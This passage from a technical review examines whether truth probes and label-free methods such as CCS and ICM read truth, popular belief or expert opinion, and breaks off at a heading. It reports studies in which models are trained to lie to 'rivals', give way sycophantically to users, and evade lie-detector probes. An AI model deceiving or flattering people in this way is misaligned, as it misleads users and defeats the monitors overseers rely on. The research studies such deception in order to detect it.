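Sturgeon and colleagues tested part of this by giving the models biographical facts instead of an explicit persona. On Llama, 32 facts about the right person produced a difference of 0.88, facts about other people from the set produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced 0.33, so much of the effect came from historical biography in general. These numbers come from layer 30, though, where the researchers found that the probe could not distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones in chat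 format. Their figures from layer 56, including the 0.86 and 0.93, are more reliable because the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on the same check at that layer. On Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a difference in favor of the era's beliefs.

The researchers argue against the simplest version of this explanation, that the truth probe only detects what the persona would endorse. They trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The model therefore encodes endorsement separately from truth. But fit with the context could still affect the truth score in another way, and the researchers accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. A higher score for the aether than for some other falsehood therefore does not show that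 a model playing Darwin half believes in the aether.

### Transfer and context

Earlier experiments found that even irrelevant context can change a probe's score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before a statement and measured the change. For one logistic probe on Llama 2 7B, the average score of a statement was 0.50 alone, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. The score should move in these directions, but a premise made of random characters moved it about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it 90% as much. Training the probe on statements preceded by premises reduced both effects to between a half and three-fifths. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but a persona prompt is much longer than a single premise.

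In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, the model that the role-play study used. The probes covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others, but they failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its first answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

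That failure matters for the proxy because a model that agrees with a mistaken user is more like a human simulator than a model playing Darwin is. Training base models to be assistants seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on the kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70B base model and 0.62 in its chat version.

The probes also had an AUROC of about 0.55 on a set of statements made after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The researchers counted true statements in this set as lies because they violate the instruction. Under this scoring, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked obedience would score 1. The result suggests that the probes tracked neither reliably, but a low score on this set doesn't by itself show that a probe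 fails to detect truth.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of data together, it did well on each of them. They conclude that models have several truth directions, some more general than others, and that a probe trained on narrow data may miss the general ones. Poor transfer is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that models represent truth, but training a better probe requires examples of the situation in which the probe would otherwise fail. For sycophancy, the researchers could get such examples without an answer key, by checking whether the model changed its first answer under pressure. That only works if the first answer was honest, and a model that always gave its judges' opinion would never give an honest first answer.

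Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* against classifying every statement as either true or false. A model may have no information either way, and a probe trained on true and false statements has no class for such cases. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Existing two-class probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even when given a way to abstain. The probes also transferred poorly between the three subjects.

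Their own probe has three classes and uses every token instead of only the last one. It transferred better, and its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. They also point out that labels reflect what people know, while a probe is supposed to reveal what the model knows. If a model never learned where Bissau is, the claim that the city is in Congo is still labeled "false", even though the model doesn't know that it is.

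This criticism fits misconceptions awkwardly. A model's training data usually includes plenty about the brain myth, so the difficulty is that the information conflicts, not that it is missing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as a case for the third class, but they tested the class with invented names, which provide no information for either side.

### Other reasons a probe can beat the answer

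Suppose that a probe does outperform a model's answers on a set of misconceptions. The model may have known the answers and failed to give them, but Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe other ways this can happen. They compared probes with direct questions on two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was:

- In "confabulation", the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain.
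- In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong. The researchers kept this word from earlier work and don't mean that the model intends to mislead.

Only the "deception" class describes a model that represents the truth while it states the myth. If a model gives the brain myth a probability of 0.95 and a probe gives the correct answer 0.55, the probe is counted as correct, but 0.55 is barely above chance and would be weak evidence that the model knew the answer.

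The probe on GPT-J was right 62.5% of the time on a set of general yes-no questions, against 61.8% for the model's answers. The figures were 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was uncertain. Only CREAK produced a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. A weighted average of the two methods reached 90.5% on the science questions, better than either alone, so the probe hadn't captured everything the model could use to answer.

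The probe also had the advantage of learning from labeled training questions, while the model answered without any examples. To see how much this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the correct answers. Its own answers then beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the yes-no questions. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore come from having learned the task. A fair comparison on misconceptions would give the probe and the model the same labeled examples and report how often their answers disagree with high confidence.

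### Decodable, used and believed

The claim that a model "represents the truth" can mean at least three things. The truth is decodable if a probe can recover it from the model's activations. The model uses the truth if that information affects its output. Saying that the model believes the truth is a stronger claim, since the information must guide its answers and reasoning consistently across situations.

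The claim that the truth can be decoded from the model has the most support. Probes by Marks and Tegmark and by Ying and colleagues are good at telling whether simple factual statements are true, but a probe that succeeds on uncontroversial facts may be tracking common belief. The evidence on misconceptions is weaker because it comes from TruthfulQA, which contains surface cues, and from historical beliefs that few people now hold.

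Researchers test whether a model uses its representation of truth by intervening on the activations. Schouten and colleagues shifted a model's representation of a premise away from "true", and the scores of statements that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. But a direction that decodes truth well may have little effect on a model's answers, or may make them worse. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1 8B along several of their directions and measured its preference for correct answers over wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened this preference slightly on average, while the general direction weakened it slightly. They suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its answers. Conversely, in experiments by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, one existing two-class probe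 transferred poorly to new subjects but influenced outputs almost as strongly as their own probe did.

No single measurement establishes belief. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe scores, willingness to defend a claim and reasoning that follows from it, without claiming that models literally have beliefs. Their measures agreed to some extent for fine-tuned personas. The models defended about 7% of statements with a probe score one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. This relationship is weak and comes from layer 30, where the probe was unreliable in chat format. For the misaligned model, the relationship disappeared among statements of the same category. *Cognitive Dissonance* likewise treats a confident disagreement between probe and answer as necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe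 one thing and say another.

To recover the correct answer to a misconception, a researcher only needs that answer to be decodable from the model's representations. Extrapolating to superhuman knowledge takes more than this, and evidence that the model uses a truth feature in many kinds of reasoning would help. We would then have reason to expect training to produce the feature for new questions too, which we don't have if a pattern just happens to match the labels on known facts. For misconceptions that a model states unprompted, the closest evidence of such use is still the experiment of Li and colleagues, which used small models from 2023 and derived its truth direction from the same benchmark on which it tried to improve scores.

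## Can misconceptions tell a truth signal from a human-belief signal?

A probe that sorts simple facts correctly could be reading either a truth signal in the model's activations, which tracks whether a claim is true, or a human-belief signal, which tracks whether people believe it. Both signals help a model predict text, because what a writer says next depends on the writer's beliefs as well as on the facts. "Paris is in France" is both true and widely believed, and "Zagreb is in Japan" is neither, so no score on statements like these can show which signal the probe reads. The two signals give opposite answers on misconceptions, which are false but widely believed.

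### The objection from correlates

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that truth probes may find only a correlate of truth, a property that the true statements in the training data happen to share. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B using labeled statements about cities, animals, inventions and other subjects, then tested the probes on scientific facts. Probes at the model's last layer were right 82.6% of the time. On negated versions of the same statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing.

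They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 52.6%, or 60.1% at the best of the three layers tried. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

Later researchers got better transfer by training on both affirmative and negated statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann also make an argument that doesn't depend on negation. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, so they leave out debatable claims. Among the remaining statements, a property such as "commonly believed" or "found in many textbooks" matches the labels about as well as truth does. If some labels are wrong, it may match them better. For example, a labeler who believes the brain myth marks it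 "true", and that label favors a probe that detects popular belief over one that detects truth.

The usual control separates truth from the likelihood of the text, but not from popular belief. In Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, truth correlates negatively with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations), so a probe that works on them isn't simply detecting likely text. But nearly everyone knows that "Paris is not in France" is false, so popular belief still agrees with truth. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty separating a model's "beliefs" from commonly held ones in their own work.

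### A worked example

Suppose a researcher collects 100 statements, half of them true, and surveys the public about each one. The majority is right about 80 of them. The other 20 are ten popular falsehoods and ten truths that most people reject. One probe reads truth perfectly, and another reads majority belief perfectly.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy on the 80 | Accuracy on the 20 | Accuracy on all 100 |
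|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Popular belief | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A belief probe that is wrong on the 20 misconceptions and right on the other 80 statements has an overall accuracy of 80%, so it could be mistaken for a decent but imperfect truth probe. AUROC doesn't help, because the belief probe's overall AUROC is also 0.80 if it gives the same score to every believed claim and a lower one to every disbelieved claim. With only five misconceptions among the 100 statements, its accuracy would be 95%. The researcher therefore has to report results on the misconceptions separately.

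A real probe may also read a mixture of the two signals. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let h be 1 if most people believe it and −1 if they don't. A probe that gives truth the weight a and belief the weight b produces the score

s = at + bh

The score is (a + b)t on the 80 statements, where h equals t, and (a − b)t on the 20 misconceptions, where h equals −t. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the scores are 1 or −1 on the 80 and 0.2 or −0.2 on the 20. The probe classifies every statement correctly and has an AUROC of 1.0, although popular belief supplies 40% of its weight. If the truth signal were half as strong on another set of questions and the belief signal were unchanged, the same probe would get every misconception in that set wrong, because 0.3 − 0.4 is negative.

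So if a probe classifies all 20 statements correctly, truth outweighed popular belief on them, but belief may still have contributed to its scores. Comparing the size of the scores in the two groups can reveal this, because a probe that tracks only truth would give scores of equal size in both. However, smaller scores on the 20 could also mean that the model represents the truth less clearly where its training text conflicts.

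### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied what happens when a probe's training labels fit two readings equally well. In the experiment, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and which letter stands for which value changes from trial to trial.

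Each trial has a true bit and an answer that the game prescribes. With an ally, these are always the same. Training a probe on ally trials to read the truth therefore uses the same data and labels as training it to read the prescribed answer, and produces the same weights, so those trials can't show whether the probe reads the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

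With a rival, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites. If someone swaps the two labels, every true-false pair that a probe ranked correctly becomes a wrongly ranked one, and vice versa. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 for truth on the rival trials must then have an AUROC of 0.25 for the prescribed answer:

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

This follows from the labels alone, so confirming it in an experiment checks the code and reveals nothing about the model.

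In the main experiment, Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial. A probe trained only on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on the rival trials, measured at the last layer over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still recoverable. A researcher who saw only the first score could wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

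Another experiment shows even more clearly that a probe can score well on ally trials without tracking the truth on rival trials. Jayabahu prompted Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals and compared a probe trained under that prompt with one trained under a differently worded prompt. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986. The label argument also doesn't predict whether a given probe will track the truth on rival trials. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes trained on ally trials mostly tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

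Jayabahu acknowledges several confounds in comparing 0.006 with 1.000. The better probe had about twice as many training examples, roughly 700 versus 350, and it was trained on labeled rival trials. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt.

In a variant that addresses the last point, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in the later layers of one model, but no model in this variant reliably deceived rivals. Recovering the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu shifted the main model's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

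The argument about labels also applies to misconceptions. Ordinary facts correspond to the ally trials, misconceptions to the rival trials, and popular belief to the prescribed answer. If a researcher trains a probe only on ordinary facts, the labels don't determine whether it tracks truth or popular belief. On statements where the majority is wrong, the probe's AUROCs for truth and for popular belief again sum to one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth would have 0.9 for popular belief, and the low score wouldn't show that the model didn't represent the truth.

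The numbers from Jayabahu's game don't apply here, since popular belief plays no part in it. The remedy does apply, but only to questions with an answer key, where a researcher can add misconceptions with expert labels to the training data so that popular belief fits the labels poorly. Nobody can supply such labels for superhuman knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that methods that use no labels have a related ambiguity.

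### Published expert opinion as a rival

A probe that gets all 20 of the separating statements right may still be reading something other than truth. Answer keys such as that of *TruthfulQA* come from published sources, so a signal for "what reference works say" would match the key on every item. Such a test can't distinguish truth from published expert opinion, just as the ally trials can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer.

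A short calculation shows what the 20 statements can achieve. Suppose that the researcher starts with equal odds on three hypotheses: the probe reads truth, it reads popular belief, or it reads published expert opinion. The truth and expert-opinion hypotheses both predict a perfect score with probability 1. The popular-belief hypothesis predicts a score of 0%, so it gives a perfect score a probability of 0. By Bayes' rule,

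P(truth | perfect score) = (⅓ × 1) / (⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1) = ½

The probability of published expert opinion is also ½. The test has eliminated popular belief, but it hasn't favored truth over expert opinion. Another thousand misconceptions with published answers would leave both at ½. A researcher who began by thinking truth twice as likely as expert opinion would still think so afterwards. In practice, surveys measure belief imperfectly and probes make mistakes, but the relative probability of truth and expert opinion stays the same as long as the answer key comes from the experts.

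The conclusion then depends on other reasons for expecting a model to have one signal or the other. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that a model may track truth because this helps it predict text, much as evolution gave people some ability to track truth while selecting only for reproductive fitness. But the same reasoning supports a signal for expert opinion. To predict an encyclopedia's text, a model needs to represent what encyclopedias say, and a truth signal would make its predictions worse where the encyclopedia is wrong.

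Some experiments bear indirectly on whether a probe tracks truth or what reference works say. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model recalls facts, and break down when judging a statement requires computing and storing intermediate results. A probe that tracks what reference works say would fail this way, since no one has written down the results of most computations. But a probe for truth would also fail if the model did the computation badly or represented its result along another direction. Marks and Tegmark's results favor the truth reading, because their probes worked on comparisons between pairs of numbers, and reference works spell out few of those comparisons.

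Tests of whether a model has beliefs don't settle the question either. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief: accuracy, use, coherence, and uniformity across subjects. It reports that large models are strongly sensitive to truth, that shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changes what the models do, and that coherence is moderate. A signal for published expert opinion could meet all four criteria on questions that experts have answered. It would be accurate there, a model could use it, and good reference works are largely coherent.

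### Claims that sound like myths

Other rivals are easier to expose. For example, a model may have a feature for claims that sound like myths, whether or not they are false. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features extracted from language models, lists a feature of Llama 3.1 8B labeled "phrases and words related to debunking myths and misconceptions". When active, it raises the probability of the words "myth", "falsehood" and "false". Another entry describes a feature for misconceptions about health and society, which raises the probability of words including "myths", "stereotypes" and "commonly". The labels are only summaries, and the features may respond more to discussion of myths than to claims that sound like them. Still, a model trained on thousands of articles debunking myths could easily learn what myths sound like.

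If the 20 separating statements were all popular falsehoods, a probe that read this feature would score 100% on them. So would a probe that called everything false. This is why the worked example included ten truths that most people reject. A fuller control varies the truth of a claim and its myth-like wording independently:

| Statement | Truth | Expert opinion | Popular belief | Myth cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
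| People use only 10% of their brains. | False | False | True | False |
| It is a myth that people use only 10% of their brains. | True | True | False | True |
| Bananas are slightly radioactive. | True | True | False | False |
| It is a myth that bananas are slightly radioactive. | False | False | True | True |

The last column gives the verdicts of a probe that rejects anything that sounds like a myth and accepts anything that sounds like a correction. The popular-belief column assumes that most people believe the brain claim and reject the banana claim, which a survey would have to confirm. Popular belief gives the wrong answers on the two brain statements, where myth cues give the right ones. Both give the wrong answers on the two banana statements, so a probe has to do well on all four kinds of statement to rule out both explanations. The columns for truth and expert opinion are identical,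 and rewording the statements can't separate the two.

The fourth statement is a false debunking. These are especially useful because their correcting tone suggests truth even though they are false. However, "It is a myth that" works as a negation, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations that had nothing to do with myths. The researcher should therefore include the plain version, "Bananas are not slightly radioactive", as a control. If the probe gets the plain negation right and the false debunking wrong, the correcting tone is a more likely cause than the negation. Style can also distinguish surprising truths, because many of them circulate in lists of trivia. Invented trivia, false but written in the same style, would expose a probe that relies on that style.

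Existing collections of misconceptions don't have this balance. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested several automatic scores on TruthfulQA's 817 pairs of true and false answers. A score based on cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.365, and a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another had 0.311, so both usually ranked the misconceptions above the true answers. A logistic regression reached 0.731, but the paper attributes this to length and hedging, two of the surface cues that Namjoo and colleagues used. A truth probe with an AUROC of about 0.7 on these pairs would have done no better than a classifier that relies on those two cues.

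### What existing probes have shown

The test in the worked example would train a probe on ordinary facts, freeze its weights, and then score it on claims whose popularity a survey has measured. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments lack the survey, train on the misconceptions themselves, or use false beliefs that few people hold.

*How well do truth probes generalise*, a report on the forum LessWrong, is the closest in design. It trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, varying the layer, the method and the training data, which came from 18 datasets. It then compared each probe's accuracy on datasets the probe hadn't seen with the accuracy of probes trained directly on those datasets. The best probe recovered 92.8% of the directly trained probes' accuracy on average. The report also tested all the probes on TruthfulQA. It concludes that, among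 the probes that recovered more than 80%, 94.6% of them measured something beyond the likelihood of a statement. Many of the probes did worse than prompting the model to give well-calibrated answers.

The report presents TruthfulQA as a way of telling what a model believes from what people are likely to say, but in the comments its author doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from what humans think. One of the two researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* agreed. Nobody can split a probe's TruthfulQA score into the 80 and the 20 without a survey of what people believe.

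Li and colleagues trained and tested their probes on TruthfulQA's answers. If the myths really are popular, the probes can't simply be detecting popular belief, but they could be detecting any other property that separates the benchmark's true answers from its false ones. After finding the best direction, they trained another probe constrained to be at right angles to it, which also did better than chance. They take this to mean that truth occupies several dimensions, but it would also happen if one direction carried truth and another carried hedging or a correcting tone.

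Role-play experiments separate truth from what a character believes. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the direction for a character's endorsement was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's direction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) went further by building tests for particular signals that a probe might track instead of truth. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician, and also as the ordinary assistant. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the prompt.

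They also built three datasets in which truth runs against another property:

- For likelihood, earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation.
- For a character's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the model has to answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right one, "[11]".

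The table gives the AUROC for truth of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

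The first three probes come from earlier work, and all of them favored wrong answers that followed the prompt over right answers that didn't. Von Klinski and colleagues developed the fourth, and included training questions where the prompt calls for the wrong answer, so that the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a proxy for truth. Jayabahu used the same remedy, and here it also improved results on characters that weren't in the probe's training data.

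However, the experiment doesn't test popular belief. Most people agree with the assistant that the Earth is round and that the Moon landing happened, so a probe that tracked majority opinion could have scored well against the flat-earther and the conspiracy theorist. The researchers also discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the answer key, which removed any misconception the assistant would repeat.

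Their results on Gemma 4 31B suggest that the list of rivals is incomplete. The probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three special datasets, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Something other than likelihood, the character's belief or compliance with a format must have caused this failure, and the researchers have not identified it.

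## Do methods without labels find truth when human belief stands out more?

A supervised probe learns the mistakes of the people who label its training data. Suppose 70% of the public believes the brain myth, and a researcher asks five randomly chosen people to label it. The majority will be wrong about 84% of the time, and adding more labelers makes a wrong majority almost certain. Label-free methods are natural candidates here because no labeler can pass on a misconception to them. But a model represents many things besides truth, and without labels something else must determine which of these a method finds.

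### What the loss of Contrast-Consistent Search rewards

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) completes each question with "Yes" and with "No", removes the average effect of each word, and looks for weights that give the two versions confident probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose one activation is 7 for "Yes" and 1 for "No" on the brain question, and 5 for "Yes" and 3 for "No" on the question of whether bananas are slightly radioactive. These numbers mainly reflect the added word, since "Yes" is higher both times. Subtracting the averages, 6 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", leaves 1 and −1 for the brain question and −1 and 1 for the banana question. A probe that multiplies these values by 3 and applies the logistic function gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 on the brain question and 0.05 on the banana question.

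The two probabilities for each question add up to 1, so the consistency term of the loss is zero. The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability, which is less than 0.003. The probe therefore has a very low loss, but it gets both answers wrong. The table adds two ordinary questions and two other probes. It shows the probability that each probe gives to "Yes", under the same assumption that most people don't think bananas are radioactive.

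| Question | Truth probe | Popular-belief probe | Geography probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people use only 10% of their brains? | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Are bananas slightly radioactive? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Is Paris in France? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Is Zagreb in Japan? | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If each probe assigns the remaining probability to "No", all three have the same loss on every question. The last probe only detects whether a question is about geography.

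Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these consistency properties. But people's beliefs can satisfy them too. Someone who believes the brain myth accepts the claim and rejects its negation, and will usually also reject the claim that people use their whole brain. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the problem is completely general. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The probe

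p(yes) = h, p(no) = 1 − h

has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss can't go any lower, so every way of dividing the questions into two groups has a probe that is optimal for CCS.

A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. If a researcher takes any probe and replaces p with 1 − p on whichever questions they like, the answers to those questions reverse but the loss stays the same. (This holds for a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The original slightly favors low ones.)

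The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe may be unable to express an arbitrary division, and the training procedure may favor some divisions over others. So CCS could still find truth in practice, but only because of the model's activations and the training procedure, since the loss itself doesn't favor truth.

### Why the strongest feature wins

The original CCS results already pointed to such a reason. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, 4 points above the models' own answers but well below a supervised probe's 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data points vary most. They applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations and classified each question by its position along the top direction. This method doesn't use the consistency loss, yet it was 70.1%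 accurate. CCS itself sometimes worked well when trained on a single pair. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often salient, accounting for much of the variation between the "Yes" and "No" versions.

If that is why the method works, it should fail where something else varies more. Take the earlier example of 100 statements, where truth and popular belief agree on 80 and disagree on 20. Suppose that a model represents the two along separate directions at right angles, with strengths a and b, and that nothing else varies. As before, t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and h does the same for popular belief. If truth is 10% stronger (a = 1.1, b = 1), the position of a statement along the top direction is proportional to

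1.1t + 0.85h

and all 100 statements come out right. If belief is 10% stronger, the two weights swap. The method then still gets the 80 ordinary statements right, but it gets all 20 misconceptions wrong. (This assumes that someone has chosen which end of the scale means "true" so that the ordinary statements come out right.) Real activations are noisier, so the change would be less abrupt. But a small difference in salience could still decide whether a label-free method looks like a success or a failure on misconceptions.

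### Experiments with a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues at Google tested whether CCS and similar methods would pick up a more prominent feature than the intended one. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to chance. PCA, a clustering method and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and some of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

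A more realistic version introduced a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and each review came with her opinion, which was positive or negative at random. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. With a version of another model, T5, that had been trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

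This resembles a shared misconception, because everyone in the prompt's story agrees with Alice. But the probes may not have been tracking anyone's belief. In the prompt, Alice's opinion and the answer being tested each contain the word "positive" or "negative", and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could get the same results just by detecting whether the two words match.

Their next experiment avoids this problem. The task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, and it included the reason, which was that she dislikes capitalism. In the new examples she hadn't yet given an opinion, so the probe had no word to match. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The rest gave the right answer for companies, although the probes differed only in their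 random starting weights. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer.

In all these experiments, a supervised probe trained on the same activations worked well, so the models still represented the right answers, but the label-free methods failed to select them.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if researchers add more consistency requirements. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues think a model is likely to have many truth-like features, whereas Burns had argued that it has only a few, which researchers could examine one by one.

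### Internal coherence maximization

The label-free method that Wen and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA in 2025, internal coherence maximization (ICM), replaces the probe with a search for a good set of labels. It relies mainly on mutual predictability, which measures how well a model can guess each label after seeing all the others. The researchers put the other claims and their labels in the prompt, ask for the probability of the remaining label, and add up the logarithms over the whole set:

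P = Σ log p(label of claim i | claim i, all other labeled claims)

The overall score is

U = αP − I

where I counts the contradictions between labels and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can settle on giving every claim the same label, which is perfectly predictable and useless.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

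1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the current ones.
3. It looks for contradictions and changes labels to resolve them where this raises the score.
4. It keeps the result if the score has gone up. If the score has gone down by d, it keeps the result with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.

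The algorithm can return to an example and relabel it. It sometimes accepts a worse score, which helps it escape from a poor set of early labels.

ICM's score does not measure truth. Suppose a dataset contains four claims and the model, given the other three labels, assigns each label a probability of 0.8 if they all follow the truth and 0.9 if they all follow popular belief. Neither set contains a contradiction. With α at 50, the researchers' starting value, the true labels score 50 × 4 × ln 0.8 = −44.6 and the popular ones score 50 × 4 × ln 0.9 = −21.1, so a search that works properly picks the popular labels. ICM also relies on the model's outputs, so it is label-free only in the weak sense that Burns described.

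In practice ICM did very well. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on labels from ICM, reference labels, or labels from GPT-4o, a commercial assistant. The last column gives the best result of a CCS probe.

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Checking solutions to math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
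| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | Not reported |

For the helpfulness task, each reference label came from a single human annotator, and ICM beat them. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

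ICM did no better than chance on a task designed to have no salient answer. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and had the algorithm pick the better poem of each pair. It failed because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favors the sun. With a misconception, the right concept may instead be present in the model but weaker than a rival.

Wen and colleagues' test of superhuman ability, the blog task, doesn't settle what happens when a human belief stands out more than the truth. The annotators never contradicted themselves but were only 53.8% accurate on the training pairs. Wen and colleagues didn't report whether the annotators shared a mistaken rule that the model might also have learned. The model may also have needed little eliciting. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment, Llama was already about 75% accurate without any examples,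 10 percentage points higher than in the original, possibly because of a different prompt format.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labeled all 256 examples. Without an answer key, a user couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop the search.

They found a more specific problem with the TruthfulQA result. The contradiction check was supposed to prevent two different answers from both being labeled true. For TruthfulQA, it grouped the answers to each question by their correct labels and required every answer in a group to receive the same label. Several incompatible wrong answers, such as different cities given as Europe's largest non-capital city, therefore had to be all true or all false. If the model recognized one of them as wrong, the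 check could correct the others. Some information from the answer key therefore reached a method that was supposed to have none. This may not explain most of the result, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA when Wen and colleagues removed the check.

### The 2026 stress tests

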